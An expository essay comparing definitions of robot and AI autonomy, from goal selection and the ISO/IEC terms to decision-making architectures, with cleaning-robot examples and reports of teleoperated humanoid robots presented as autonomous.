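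A system can have its own goals without having new ones. The first two rows are surprising because many people would say that an autonomous thing creates its own goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay reply that the Unix operating system acquires a goal every time a user starts a process, and few people would call it autonomous. A program that generates goals at random within some domain isn't autonomous either. But someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema decides autonomously, even if both options already existed.

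If autonomy means choosing goals, the choice has to be between top-level goals, because every problem-solving program chooses between subgoals. A chess program, for example, selects which piece to attack only as a means of winning.

Covrigaru and Lindsay reject the alternative explanation for the chess computer, that machines are predictable and animals are not. On what they call the standard scientific view, a dog obeys physical law as strictly as a computer does, and quantum randomness makes no difference at that scale. Chaotic systems are deterministic but still unpredictable, so a dog's unpredictability is no evidence that it isn't deterministic. If dogs are both deterministic and autonomous, determinism can't prevent a machine from being autonomous.

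The argument is valid, but it persuades only people who accept both claims about dogs. Covrigaru and Lindsay concede that many scientists, and most other people, doubt that all behaviour is deterministic.

Their full account has ten characteristics, all matters of degree. An autonomous system selects top-level goals, has some homeostatic ones, always has some goal in progress, and lasts much longer than it takes to achieve one goal. It stays viable in changing surroundings, attends to some stimuli and ignores others, and moves in varied and fluid ways. It responds to information as well as to physical force. No outsider needs to control any of its functions fully, and once it is running it needs no more programming, although people may teach it through its senses.

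Covrigaru and Lindsay add that autonomy belongs to an observer's description of a system, not to the system itself. Two people who describe the same robot differently could then both be right, which is a problem for an inspector. But some of the criteria are less subjective than this suggests. For example, it is a matter of fact whether a planner's memory contains one top-level goal or two.

Covrigaru and Lindsay's main criteria are also fairly easy to meet. An engineer could give the planning robot two permanent goals, "keep the floor clean" and "keep the battery above 20%", and a rule for which comes first. Both goals would be top-level and homeostatic, and the robot would have a way of selecting between them. Covrigaru and Lindsay could call it autonomous to a small degree, but choosing between goals in this way does not make it deeply different from other machines.

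### Generating goals from motivations

Suppose the family moves away and leaves its cleaning robot in the empty flat. The robot works and is fully charged, but there is no dirt and nobody gives it instructions. If it can only select among its stored goals, it has nothing to do.

In *Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) use Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software, to distinguish objects, agents and autonomous agents. An agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent that also has motivations. A motivation is a source of action that doesn't derive from any further goal, and the system uses it to generate goals. An agent without motivations has to get its goals from someone else.

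A very simple motivation would be a counter for each room that records the hours since the robot's last visit. When a counter reaches 24, the program creates the goal of visiting that room, without anyone telling the robot to go there. If the robot last visited the kitchen 20 hours ago and the bedroom 9 hours ago, it will create the kitchen goal in 4 hours and the bedroom goal in 15.

Covrigaru and Lindsay would probably not be persuaded, because they hold that a deterministic system gets new goals only from outside or by constructing subgoals, and visiting the kitchen looks like a subgoal of keeping all the counters low. The disagreement is about whether "keep the counters low" is another goal or something different in kind. With a single counter rule, it is hard to see a difference. The case for a difference is stronger for robots with a very general drive, such as increasing their own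 knowledge and skills. Researchers have built learning systems of this kind, which discover and set their own tasks. Their designers still choose the drive, but they don't have to know which tasks the systems will set.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive from motivational autonomy. A drone that finds its own route to coordinates from its operator has executive autonomy, because it controls the means. To have motivational autonomy, it would also need its own goals. In conference slides, Castelfranchi (2011) calls this second kind "goal autonomy" and describes it as the complete form of autonomy.

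Castelfranchi also treats autonomy as a relation. A system is autonomous from something, for a particular goal and in a particular context, so it may be independent of its owner but not of its surroundings. The rule-based robot needs no help from its owner to reach the dock, but it depends on the infrared signal. The planning robot doesn't need the signal, but its owner can send it somewhere else by typing in another square.

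### Making one's own laws

A robot might generate its own goals but still judge them by a standard that somebody else wrote. Smithers thinks true autonomy requires the robot to make the standard too, and he closely connects this with having its own identity. His reason is partly practical, since a robot in the places where people live will often face situations it has never experienced. These places are stable on a large scale but change a great deal locally. In a flat, for example, bags, chairs and children move around within fixed walls.

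This reason doesn't fully support his conclusion. The planning robot copes with many new arrangements of chairs by using the same search method each time. For the argument to work, there must also be situations in which the method or the goal is wrong and no new route would help. A robot that finds a sleeping baby on the floor should perhaps stop giving a clean floor top priority. But a designer who had thought of babies could have programmed the robot to do that, so the argument is strongest for situations that no designer has thought of.

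In Yamada's account, a reactive system perceives, remembers, describes its situation and moves. A weakly autonomous system also evaluates what it perceives and remembers in order to select an action. A strongly autonomous system can revise its whole way of evaluating and deciding, including the goals behind it, which Yamada says takes more than adjusting parameters. The trained cleaning robot therefore wouldn't become strongly autonomous just by continuing to adjust its parameters towards the same reward.

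Another strong version holds that a goal belongs to a system because the system is continually trying to keep its own body stable. Food matters to an animal because the animal will die without it. A cleaning robot with a flat battery, by contrast, loses nothing permanently, since somebody can carry it to the dock a month later and it will work as before. Its battery goal is homeostatic in Covrigaru and Lindsay's sense, but the owner, not the robot, suffers if the robot fails to achieve it. A machine that fell apart unless it kept repairing itself would be a better candidate for having goals of its own.

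### The ISO/IEC definition

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) uses a strong goal definition of autonomy. It calls a system autonomous if it can change its "intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or supervision. A system that only functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". ISO's robotics vocabulary uses "autonomy" for something very similar to this second category, so the same cleaning robot is autonomous under the robotics vocabulary and only automated under the AI one.

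The rest of the ISO/IEC vocabulary fits this strict usage. It defines a robot as an "automation system" and an AI agent as an automated entity that takes actions to achieve its goals, so having goals is not enough for autonomy. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, which means operating while constrained by external intervention, control or oversight.

How many robots qualify depends on how "intended" is interpreted. Many household robots stop cleaning and return to the dock when the battery runs low. Their designers intended both activities and the switch between them, so on the more natural reading the intended goal hasn't changed. A robot that follows spoken instructions doesn't qualify either, because somebody else changes its goal. On this reading very few robots would meet the definition, and perhaps none of those on sale, whereas autonomy would be common if returning to the dock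 counted as modifying a goal.

In its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, the Bavarian research institute bidt points out a conflict with other definitions. The German engineering academy acatech requires an autonomous system to achieve a predetermined goal, and the US framework ALFUS refers to goals assigned by human operators. bidt also asks how a machine's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. For example, someone who pays for a cleaning robot usually doesn't want it to choose a different task.

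### The case for requiring goals

These definitions are attractive because they separate an agent from a tool that merely runs unattended. A landmine and a household robot can both operate for months without help. Goodrich and colleagues could separate the two by the range of things they can do, but goal selection gives a clearer boundary. The mine has no alternative to exploding when someone steps on it, and it has no mechanism for ranking one purpose above another. The difference also matters to whoever deploys a machine. If it selects its own goals, she has to know whether it will keep doing its job, as well as whether it can do it.

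Goal definitions also keep "autonomy" close to its use in ethics and law, as Smithers wanted. Hardly anyone would call an enslaved craftsman autonomous, because he lacks control over what he works for. Yet he may work for weeks without anyone interfering, and he would then score very well on a measure that counts interventions.

This usage has affected engineering too. In SAE International's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an engineer called Nichols explains that *J3016* discourages calling cars "autonomous" because the word suggests self-governance, whereas even systems not yet on the market follow an algorithm. He compares them to windscreen wipers, which also keep going by themselves once somebody switches them on.

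Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) argue that using human terms for technical functions leads people to attribute human values, and perhaps responsibility, to machines, and to confuse what is the case with what ought to be. In ethics, a person's autonomy is a reason to respect her choices, whereas a robot's ability to change its goals is a fact about its controller and doesn't by itself oblige anyone to respect it. The risk of confusion is a good reason to keep the ethical and technical meanings apart, but not an objection to having a technical term for machines that select goals. The confusion may well be worse with the weaker definitions, which already count robot vacuum cleaners as autonomous.

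### The regress objection

The main objection to the stronger definitions is that somebody installed every rule by which a machine chooses its goals. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that makes a robot choose between cleaning and charging. The choice follows from her rule, so it seems to be hers rather than the robot's. She could add a second rule that lets the robot revise the first, but she would have written that rule too, and the same is true of any further rule she adds. Covrigaru and Lindsay accept this premise and write that a system's initial structure determines, in one way or another, all the goals it will ever have.

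Their answer is that autonomy never required new goals, only a choice among goals the system already has. This addresses where the goals come from, but the objection also concerns where the system's way of choosing comes from. For that, they need their argument about determinism. If animals and people are physical systems, their ways of choosing also came from somewhere, such as genes, upbringing and surroundings. The objection would then rule out autonomy in people as well as robots.

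Someone could reply that an engineer installs goals differently from parents or evolution, because she has a purpose in mind and can change the program later. Her ability to change it seems more important than her purpose, because it leaves the robot permanently dependent on her. It also relates to one of Covrigaru and Lindsay's criteria, that others may influence an autonomous system through its senses but need not get inside and change it. A robot whose manufacturer rewrites its priorities overnight does badly on that criterion, and would do better if nobody could change it in this way, even if the same engineer had written its first program.

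A further reply is that as a robot learns, its engineer's purposes explain less and less of what it pursues. Two identical robots might go from the factory to different homes, and a year later one might spend its free time mapping cupboards while the other follows the cat. Because their design was the same, the difference must come from what happened to each robot after it left the factory. The homes are also outside influences, however, so learning doesn't make either robot the origin of its own goals.

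On the account that starts from the body, it matters whom a goal serves, not who put it there. Even if an engineer built the first self-repairing machine, its repairs would keep that machine in existence. It is less clear why this should make the machine self-governing, since a system can preserve itself in a completely fixed way.

The objection does succeed against the requirement that a robot's goals have no outside origin, but people can't meet that requirement either. The objection is much weaker against definitions that require a present ability to select or revise goals, because those apply regardless of who supplied the ability.

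### What an inspector would have to find

Each of the four cleaning robots has the single job of reaching the dock. As built, they meet only the weakest of these definitions. The table shows what an inspector would need to conclude this, or to conclude that a more elaborate robot meets a stronger definition.

| What autonomy requires | Which of the four meet it | What the inspector must find |
|---|---|---|
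| Achieving assigned goals under uncertainty | Rule-based, planning and trained | The list of goals, the disturbances, the results of trials and a record of any outside help |
| Selecting among top-level goals | None | At least two goals that don't depend on each other, and whatever ranks them |
| Generating goals from motivations | None | A drive that serves no further goal, and the goals it has produced |
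| Changing the intended goal or domain of use | None | The designer's intention, and a change that nobody ordered |
| Making its own laws | None | The standards the robot started with, those it has now, and what changed them |
| Keeping its own body going | None | What the robot does to maintain itself, and what happens to it if it stops |

In the first row, the driven robot's result depends on where the inspector draws the boundary of the system. Antsaklis notes that a car together with its driver may have a high level of autonomy, while the car alone has less. If the inspector counts the remote driver as part of the cleaning robot, the pair achieves its goal under a wide range of uncertainties. Without her, the robot can't move. The driver also has many goals of her own and may stop driving to pursue one of them, but that doesn't mean the robot selects goals.

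For the second row, the inspector has to check that the goals are independent. The planning robot has one entry for the floor and one for the battery. If charging is only a means to cleaning, it is a subgoal and doesn't count. To test this, she can delete the cleaning entry and see whether the robot still keeps itself charged. She can also read the program to see directly whether one entry refers to the other.

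Both methods are harder with the trained robot. Suppose the engineer rewarded it in training for both clean floors and a charged battery. The inspector can learn from the reward what the engineer was aiming for, but not whether the finished network contains two goals, one goal or only a large set of responses. The network also has no entry for a goal that she could delete. She would have to infer the robot's goals from what it does, and it is disputed whether behaviour can support that inference.

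The ISO/IEC definition is also hard to apply because a changed goal can look like a fault, even to an inspector who has all the documents. Suppose the robot stops cleaning one afternoon and circles the kitchen table until evening. Nobody told it to, and the specification doesn't mention tables. It may have changed its goal, or a wheel sensor may have failed. Either would make it depart from its intended goal, so the inspector also needs evidence that it was working towards something else, for instance that it went back to circling after she blocked its way or moved the table.

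## Autonomy as making decisions with artificial intelligence

An engineer who could trace the internal process that led the robot to circle the kitchen table would know whether it had changed its goal or had a faulty wheel sensor. Under definitions based on decisions, this process is part of autonomy, because they require reasoning, planning or learning.

### What counts as deciding

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, says in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* that an autonomous system must "compose and select among different courses of action" by itself in order to reach its goals. In doing so, it has to draw on what it knows about itself, its circumstances and the wider world, and on its understanding of them. A system that follows prescriptive rules allowing no deviation is only automated. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022), in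 *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, trace the wording to an earlier text by Shattuck.

Composing courses of action and selecting among them are different abilities. The planning version of the cleaning robot composes routes by searching its map, then selects the shortest. A robot that could only choose between two stored routes would select without composing.

The board had previously been less strict. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, quotes its 2012 definition, which covered any capability that makes an action "automatic" or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". A machine with fixed rules could therefore have autonomy under the 2012 definition but not under the 2016 one. The board's assessment suggests that few machines met the new standard at the time. The board listed option generation among the abilities likely to arrive soon, and it noted that people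 remotely operated the vast majority of the department's robots and unmanned vehicles.

A much weaker definition comes from research on software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) call an agent autonomous if it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. They treat rationality, roughly the tendency to pursue one's goals as far as one's beliefs permit, as a separate attribute. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) accept that even a thermostat is autonomous in this sense. They don't consider it an agent, however, because it isn't flexible, meaning that it doesn't take the initiative or interact with others to solve problems.

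Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, focus instead on learning. They call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They acknowledge that the word has also come to mean something like "not under the immediate control of a human", but say they use it in a stronger sense. Their example is a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer knew the date of the trip and built in a mechanism to turn the hands by six hours, the clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer.

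The same machines can rank differently under these definitions. Suppose the rule-based cleaning robot adds a centimetre to its turning distance each time it bumps into something. Russell and Norvig would consider it somewhat autonomous, because its behaviour now depends partly on what has happened to it. The Defense Science Board would still call it automated, because it follows its rules without deviation. The planning robot easily meets the board's definition, even if an engineer supplied its map and its search method never changes. By Russell and Norvig's standard, it would be more autonomous if it had made the map itself.

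Gammelli and colleagues combine several of these ideas. Their central requirement is that a robot can make decisions using an understanding of its surroundings that it updates as new sensor data arrive. The planning robot meets this requirement even if it doesn't improve with experience.

### Choosing between two routes

The standard mathematical account of a good decision is that it maximises expected utility. For each course of action a, the robot considers the states s that its surroundings might be in, and weights the value of each outcome by the probability of that state:

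EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | o₁, …, oₜ) × U(a, s)

Here P is the probability of a state given all the sensor readings so far, and U is the value of taking action a in that state. A rational decision-maker picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the planning robot can reach the dock through a gap between the sofa and the table or by going along the wall. The gap takes 20 seconds if it is clear. If a bag is blocking it, the robot has to turn back and take the other route, which makes 80 seconds in all. The wall route always takes 40 seconds. The engineer wants the robot to dock quickly, so she sets the utility to minus the number of seconds. If the probability of a bag is 0.2, the totals are

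EU(gap) = 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−80) = −32

EU(wall) = −40

The robot should try the gap. If the family often leaves bags there and the probability is 0.5, the gap's total falls to −50 and the wall is better. The two routes are equally good when the probability is one third. The original planning robot made the same kind of calculation but treated every square as certainly free or certainly occupied.

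Robots can also act to get information. Russell and Norvig point out that a rational agent looks before it crosses a road, because looking improves its expected result. The cleaning robot could spend four seconds driving to a spot with a view of the gap, and would then take 20 seconds if the gap is clear and 40 if it isn't. If the probability of a bag is 0.5, the expected time is 4 + 10 + 20 = 34 seconds, which is shorter than for either of the other options. Looking first is the best choice if that probability is between 0.1 and 0.8.

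A rational decision can still turn out badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner. Crossing was rational given what he could perceive. Likewise, an onlooker who sees the cleaning robot back out of a blocked gap can't conclude from that alone that it made a bad decision.

A robot can also behave rationally without doing this arithmetic. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner in a world with only two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If clean squares stay clean and the robot earns a point for each clean square at each moment, with no penalty for moving, no other design can be expected to do better. The robot is then perfectly rational, although it follows only this one rule and never compares options. If there is a one-point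 penalty for each move, the same rule is irrational, because the robot keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean.

### Sifakis's five functions

*Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization* (Sifakis, 2018) describes in more detail what must happen inside the machine. It defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in its surroundings. Autonomy in this sense combines five functions, which can be illustrated with a cleaning robot in a flat with a cat.

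1. Perception interprets the sensor readings. A dark patch in the camera picture becomes a cat one metre ahead, moving left.
2. Reflection builds a model of the surroundings and keeps it up to date. The cat now has a position and a speed on the robot's map.
3. Goal management selects the goals that suit the situation. Critical goals, such as not hitting the cat, take priority over those that the robot only has to meet as well as it can, such as saving power.
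4. Planning works out how to achieve the selected goals.
5. Self-adaptation supervises the other functions and adjusts them. If the cat attacks the brushes every evening, the robot might drop the goal of cleaning at that time.

For planning, Sifakis treats the surroundings as a set of states, connected by actions that the robot controls and by events that it doesn't. A plan has to avoid the bad states and reach the target whichever events occur. If a cat may jump left or right, the plan needs a response to both. When the model is finite, an algorithm can compute a controller that includes every plan that meets the goals. Computing such a controller isn't feasible in complicated surroundings, so the robot looks only a limited number of steps ahead and relies on shortcuts and ready-made parts of plans.

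Sifakis develops the account by comparing five machines.

| Machine | What it takes in | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room temperature and the state of the heater | Switches the heater on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum |
| Automatic train shuttle | Figures for position, speed and the state of the equipment | Uses a fixed controller for safety and computes other commands on the way, to suit the load and keep passengers comfortable |
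| Chess robot | Still pictures of the board | Selects a strategy for the current position |
| Soccer robot | Moving pictures of the players and the ball | Plans in real time, combining attack and defence |
| Robot car | Data from several types of sensor about vehicles, obstacles and traffic signals | Plans in real time among a changing number of road users whose goals may conflict with its own |

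Sifakis considers the thermostat automated but not autonomous, because it has a ready-made controller and a fixed set of goals, and a temperature reading needs no interpretation. Jennings and colleagues consider it autonomous. They and Sifakis agree on how a thermostat works and disagree only about whether running unattended is enough for autonomy.

The chess robot has difficult goals and plans, but everything it needs to know is on the board and the rules never change. Covrigaru and Lindsay objected that chess computers have only one goal. Sifakis instead distinguishes the chess robot from the robot car by how easy the chess robot's surroundings are to interpret. The car has to deal with difficulties of every kind at once, including traffic rules that are hard to state formally.

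Sifakis requires an autonomous agent to use only one of the five functions. A machine that recognised cats skilfully but always responded by stopping would seem to qualify, although it makes no choice. Sifakis assigns autonomy of decision to goal management and planning. Listing which functions a machine performs and which it leaves to people is therefore more informative than just calling it autonomous. Sifakis describes levels of autonomy in this way, and a fully autonomous machine performs all five functions.

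### Why the method of choice matters

The strongest reason to require decisions is that designers can't foresee everything. The later edition of Russell and Norvig's chapter describes a sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and then pulls the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. Her routine works only if nobody interferes. The rule-based cleaning robot has the same problem inside a horseshoe of chairs, but the planning robot can compare the new arrangement with its goal and find a way out that nobody programmed.

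Planning greatly increases the number of situations a robot can handle, but the robot's designer still decides which kinds of things it can take into account. In Sifakis's account, a machine can update its model only if the changes it detects match patterns it has stored. A map that marks squares only as free or occupied can't represent a wet floor, so a robot using that map can't plan around one.

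How a robot chooses its actions also affects how to test it. Suppose the living room has 100 squares, the robot and the dock take up two of them, and three identical chairs can stand on any three of the others. At one minute per trial, testing all 152,096 arrangements would take more than a hundred days. But if the robot uses a suitable search method, an engineer can prove that the method will find a route whenever the map contains one. She can then focus her trials on whether the map is accurate and whether the robot follows its route.

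A safety inspector can't get such a proof for the trained robot if all she has is a network that turns pictures into wheel speeds. Sifakis writes that machine-learning components aren't suited to this kind of modelling and that engineers should treat them as black boxes. But tests alone may not be enough. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner report a US National Research Council committee's view that software that must be highly dependable also needs evidence from analysis. So the inspector has good reason to ask how a robot chooses, even if she doesn't care whether anyone calls it autonomous.

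### What an outsider cannot see

The same feature makes definitions based on decisions hard for an outside observer to apply. Russell and Norvig describe an agent that looks up each action in a table with an entry for every possible sequence of sensor readings. They hold that it has no autonomy, because the designer has built in all the answers. Suppose someone works out in advance what a learning robot would do after every possible sequence of readings, up to some maximum length, and stores the results in such a table. A second robot that uses the table would behave exactly like the learning robot in every test up to that length, so if only one of them is autonomous, the difference can't lie in their behaviour.

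Nobody could build this table for an interesting task. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess alone would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. An observer who sees a robot cope with a very wide range of situations can therefore infer that it uses a method more compact than a table, but she can't tell whether that method is planning, a good set of rules or a trained network.

Describing things as if they made decisions is also too easy. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who shows that one can coherently treat a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. The description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because we already have a simpler explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that this kind of description is appropriate when it is the simplest consistent one. That works as advice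 on how to describe machines, but as a test of autonomy it would mean that the cleaning robot could stop being autonomous without changing at all, because its owner had learned a simpler explanation of its behaviour from the manual.

Defenders of decision definitions can accept that outsiders often can't apply them. Anyone putting out a battery fire needs to know whether the battery contains lithium, even though that isn't visible from outside. The manufacturer and a safety inspector can read the planner's code. A regulator could therefore use the definition if the law gave her access to the code, but a soldier watching an unknown vehicle couldn't.

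### Artificial intelligence as a moving target

A definition that mentions artificial intelligence also depends on a term whose meaning keeps changing. The Defense Science Board calls artificial intelligence the primary intellectual foundation of autonomy and describes artificial intelligence as the ability of computers to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Fewer tasks fit that description as machines take over more of them. Gammelli and colleagues write that the term used to refer mainly to structured reasoning and search, but that people now closely associate it with machine learning. Someone who counted only machine learning as artificial intelligence would have to say that the planning robot uses none.

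The board's definition withstands this objection because its sentence about composing and selecting doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Sifakis argues more generally that autonomy should depend on functions, not techniques. He thinks machine learning is essential for interpreting ambiguous sensor data and coping with unpredictable surroundings, but meets only a small part of what an autonomous system needs. On this view, a planner from 1970 and a neural network can both be autonomous if they do the same job. The board's reference to "understanding" is harder to defend, since people disagree at least as much about what it takes for a machine to understand.

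### Brooks's robots without a central planner

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged the assumption that a capable robot needs to plan. According to Jennings and colleagues, the planners of the time derived from a system called STRIPS. Such a planner had a symbolic model of the world and a list of possible actions, with the conditions each action required and the facts it would add to or remove from the model. For example, a robot could go from the hall to the kitchen only if it was in the hall and the door was open. Afterwards, the planner deleted "in the hall" and added "in the kitchen".

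These systems did well in simple simulated worlds, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four possible actions at each step, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty steps, and a computer that checked a million of them per second would need nearly thirteen days. Finding a route on a small map is much easier, because many sequences lead to the same square and the computer needs to keep only the shortest. By the time a planner found the best action, the world might have changed. David Chapman also proved that in many circumstances no algorithm can be guaranteed to settle such planning problems.

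Brooks instead built robots from layers of simple behaviours, in what he called the subsumption architecture. Each behaviour continually turns sensor readings into a suggested action, without a symbolic model or any search, and one behaviour can suppress another's output. The lower layers handle basic tasks such as avoiding obstacles, and the higher layers handle more abstract ones. The rule-based cleaning robot resembles this design in a very simple form, since its rule about obstacles overrides its rule about the infrared signal. Jennings and colleagues acknowledge that the approach produced several impressive applications.

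Brooks's robots are a serious problem for the view that only a system that chooses can cope with the unexpected. If they count as choosing because the interaction between their behaviours determines what they do, then the rule-based cleaning robot also chooses, and the definition no longer separates autonomy from automation. If they don't choose, then robots can cope with many surprises without being autonomous in this sense.

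Her best answer is the more modest claim that planning helps when a robot needs information it can't currently sense, or has to move away from its goal in order to reach it. Jennings and colleagues list several weaknesses of purely reactive robots. The robot's immediate surroundings must contain enough information to show what to do, so it takes a short-term view. It is hard to see how such a robot could learn from experience. Engineers have to develop the behaviours by trial and error, and with more than about ten layers the interactions become too complex to understand. These weaknesses explain why the rule-based cleaning robot can go round an unexpected chair but fails when a cloth covers the dock's light.

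By the early 1990s, according to Jennings and colleagues, most researchers accepted that neither approach alone suited most problems. They built hybrids, often with a reactive bottom layer, a middle layer that reasoned about the surroundings, and a top layer that dealt with other agents. Such a robot can swerve at once when the cat jumps out and then plan a new route. It makes decisions in the board's sense, but some of its movements do not result from decisions.

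### Whether a trained network decides

The trained cleaning robot doesn't draw up a list of routes, so on a literal reading of the Defense Science Board's definition it neither composes courses of action nor selects among them. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition includes it, since nobody intervenes while it runs. For Sifakis, the robot performs at least perception, because it has to interpret the picture.

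Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the robot's autonomy depends on how the engineer trained it. If she rewarded runs that ended at the dock, its behaviour comes from its own experience, at least if practice before delivery counts. If she trained it to copy recordings of the planning robot, its behaviour comes from that robot's experience. In either case, if she froze the network's weights before delivery, it can't learn from anything in its new home. It may still react to new situations, but only in ways its training determined.

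The missing list of options matters less than it seems to. The engineer could replace the network's last step with one that scores fifty possible pairs of wheel speeds and picks the highest-scoring pair. The robot would then select among explicit options, yet it might drive almost exactly as before. It would be strange if this small change made an automated machine autonomous.

A better question is whether the choice depends on predicting what each option would lead to. In some learned systems, it clearly does. Gammelli and colleagues describe world models, which are networks that learn to predict how the surroundings will change. An engineer can have a robot test several movements in such a model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. This robot composes and selects in much the same way as the planning robot, even though nobody wrote its predictions by hand.

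A network that turns a picture directly into wheel speeds might do something similar internally, or it might have just learned many responses that happened to work in training. The first is plausible because researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks. But neither the network's design nor its success at reaching the dock is enough to tell which it does.

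## What people can tell by watching a robot

If a person in the next room is making a robot's choices, there is no need to ask how its network makes them. An observer judging a robot's autonomy therefore has to rule out a hidden operator first, and people have got this wrong even when standing next to the machine.

### Optimus at a party

On 10 October 2024, Tesla presented a robotaxi at a film studio in Burbank, California, where guests also met prototypes of its humanoid robot, Optimus. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), the robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. It was the first time people outside Tesla could interact with them directly. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that Optimus could babysit, mow the lawn and do "whatever you can think of".

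Unnamed people familiar with the event said afterwards that employees had remotely overseen many of the conversations and games and controlled some of the robots' abilities. The robots did use artificial intelligence to walk on their own. One of these people said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare the software. If this account is right, the robots walked autonomously but were teleoperated for much of the rest, so the answer to a guest who asked whether a robot was autonomous would have depended on the task.

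Some experienced guests didn't notice the remote control. Gene Munster, who manages an investment firm, acknowledged the reports of it and wrote that the event had "fooled" him. Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer, was more suspicious. Mezha.Media (2024) reports that he played charades with an Optimus and concluded that it was either the greatest demonstration of its kind ever or mostly the work of a remote operator. According to the Dutch technology site Tweakers, the robot's quick replies and human intonation stood out in his video. The clue was that the robot performed too well for a machine of 2024, and this kind of clue becomes less useful as machines improve.

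The clearest evidence came when a visitor asked an Optimus serving drinks whether someone was controlling it remotely. The voice from the robot answered that a human was assisting it and that it was not yet fully autonomous. This answer is still only testimony, since a program could produce the same sentence.

When Tweakers wrote about the remote control, Tesla had not publicly confirmed or denied it. Tesla had not explicitly claimed that artificial intelligence did everything, and its livestream opened with a long disclaimer, but Musk didn't mention the human help on the webcast. Fortune (2025) reports that he was more definite a year later, when he replied to a post showing Optimus practising martial arts by saying that its movements were "AI, not tele-operated". That may well be true, but people watching the clip were no better able to check it than the guests in Burbank had been.

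### NEO's remote experts

The robotics company 1X is more open about its operators. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried its household robot, NEO, in October 2025, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes what the operator told the reporter: "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

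Owners of 1X's NEO robot can schedule sessions in which a 1X employee controls it. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators in virtual reality headsets who use the robot to load the dishwasher or clear the kitchen counter. Token Runner quotes 1X's website, which describes NEO as autonomous "by default" and offers an expert for any chore the robot hasn't learned. How autonomous NEO is in a particular home depends on what its owner asks it to do, and someone who only wants doors opened may never need an operator.

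BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO's ears light up blue when an operator takes over, so anyone in the room can see that a person is in control. This works only because 1X connected the lights to the operator's session. An intruder who got in through a security flaw, like the one in DJI's vacuum cleaners, might not trigger them. A visitor who relies on the lights is therefore trusting 1X's engineering rather than judging from the robot's movements.

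Recordings of the sessions also serve as training data for NEO's own software. If the training succeeds, NEO will move much as its operators did. Observers would then find it harder and harder to tell whether NEO or an operator was in control, even as the robot took over more of the work.

### Eighty milliseconds

An observer might hope to notice the delay between an operator's movement and the robot's. In November 2026, the Chinese company Unitree announced a system that lets a person operate a humanoid robot with their whole body. The operator wears touch-sensitive gloves and sensors on the arms, legs and torso. UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* reports that in the company's video, the robots copied punches, running and a somersault, and one sparred with a person in an inflatable bear suit.

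Unitree claims a delay of about 100 milliseconds in the standard mode and 80 in a faster one. It also claims a 99.8% match between the robot's movements and the operator's in the standard mode and a 99.5% match in the faster one, but hasn't disclosed how it calculated these figures.

If the claimed delay is right, it is about two frames of ordinary video. A fist moving at five metres per second travels 40 centimetres in that time, so an observer could probably notice the lag when watching the operator and the robot side by side, but would have nothing to compare the robot's movements with if the operator were out of view.

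She could instead surprise the robot, say by rolling a ball at its feet, and time its response. People need about 200 milliseconds to start reacting to something they see. Unitree's 80 milliseconds would bring the total for a remotely controlled robot to at least 280, plus the time the camera picture takes to reach the operator. If the robot steps aside after 100 milliseconds, nobody steered that step. If it takes 400, she can't conclude anything, because some programs are slow too, and an engineer could easily add a pause to imitate a human operator.

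In the ball test, a quick reaction can show that a particular movement was automatic, but not that the robot has no operator. The robot's own software may keep it balanced and make it dodge obstacles while a person decides where it goes and what it picks up.

### Labels on videos

Most people see humanoid robots only on video, so they can't test one by rolling a ball or asking a question. They depend on what the manufacturer tells them. In October 2026, Token Runner looked at ten videos from six manufacturers and recorded whether the manufacturer said, in the video or on its page about the video, that the robot was acting by itself.

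| Label | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| States that the robot is autonomous | 3 | Figure (all three) |
| Labels part of the video | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Doesn't state it | 5 | Boston Dynamics (three), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked, because there were no captions | 1 | 1X |

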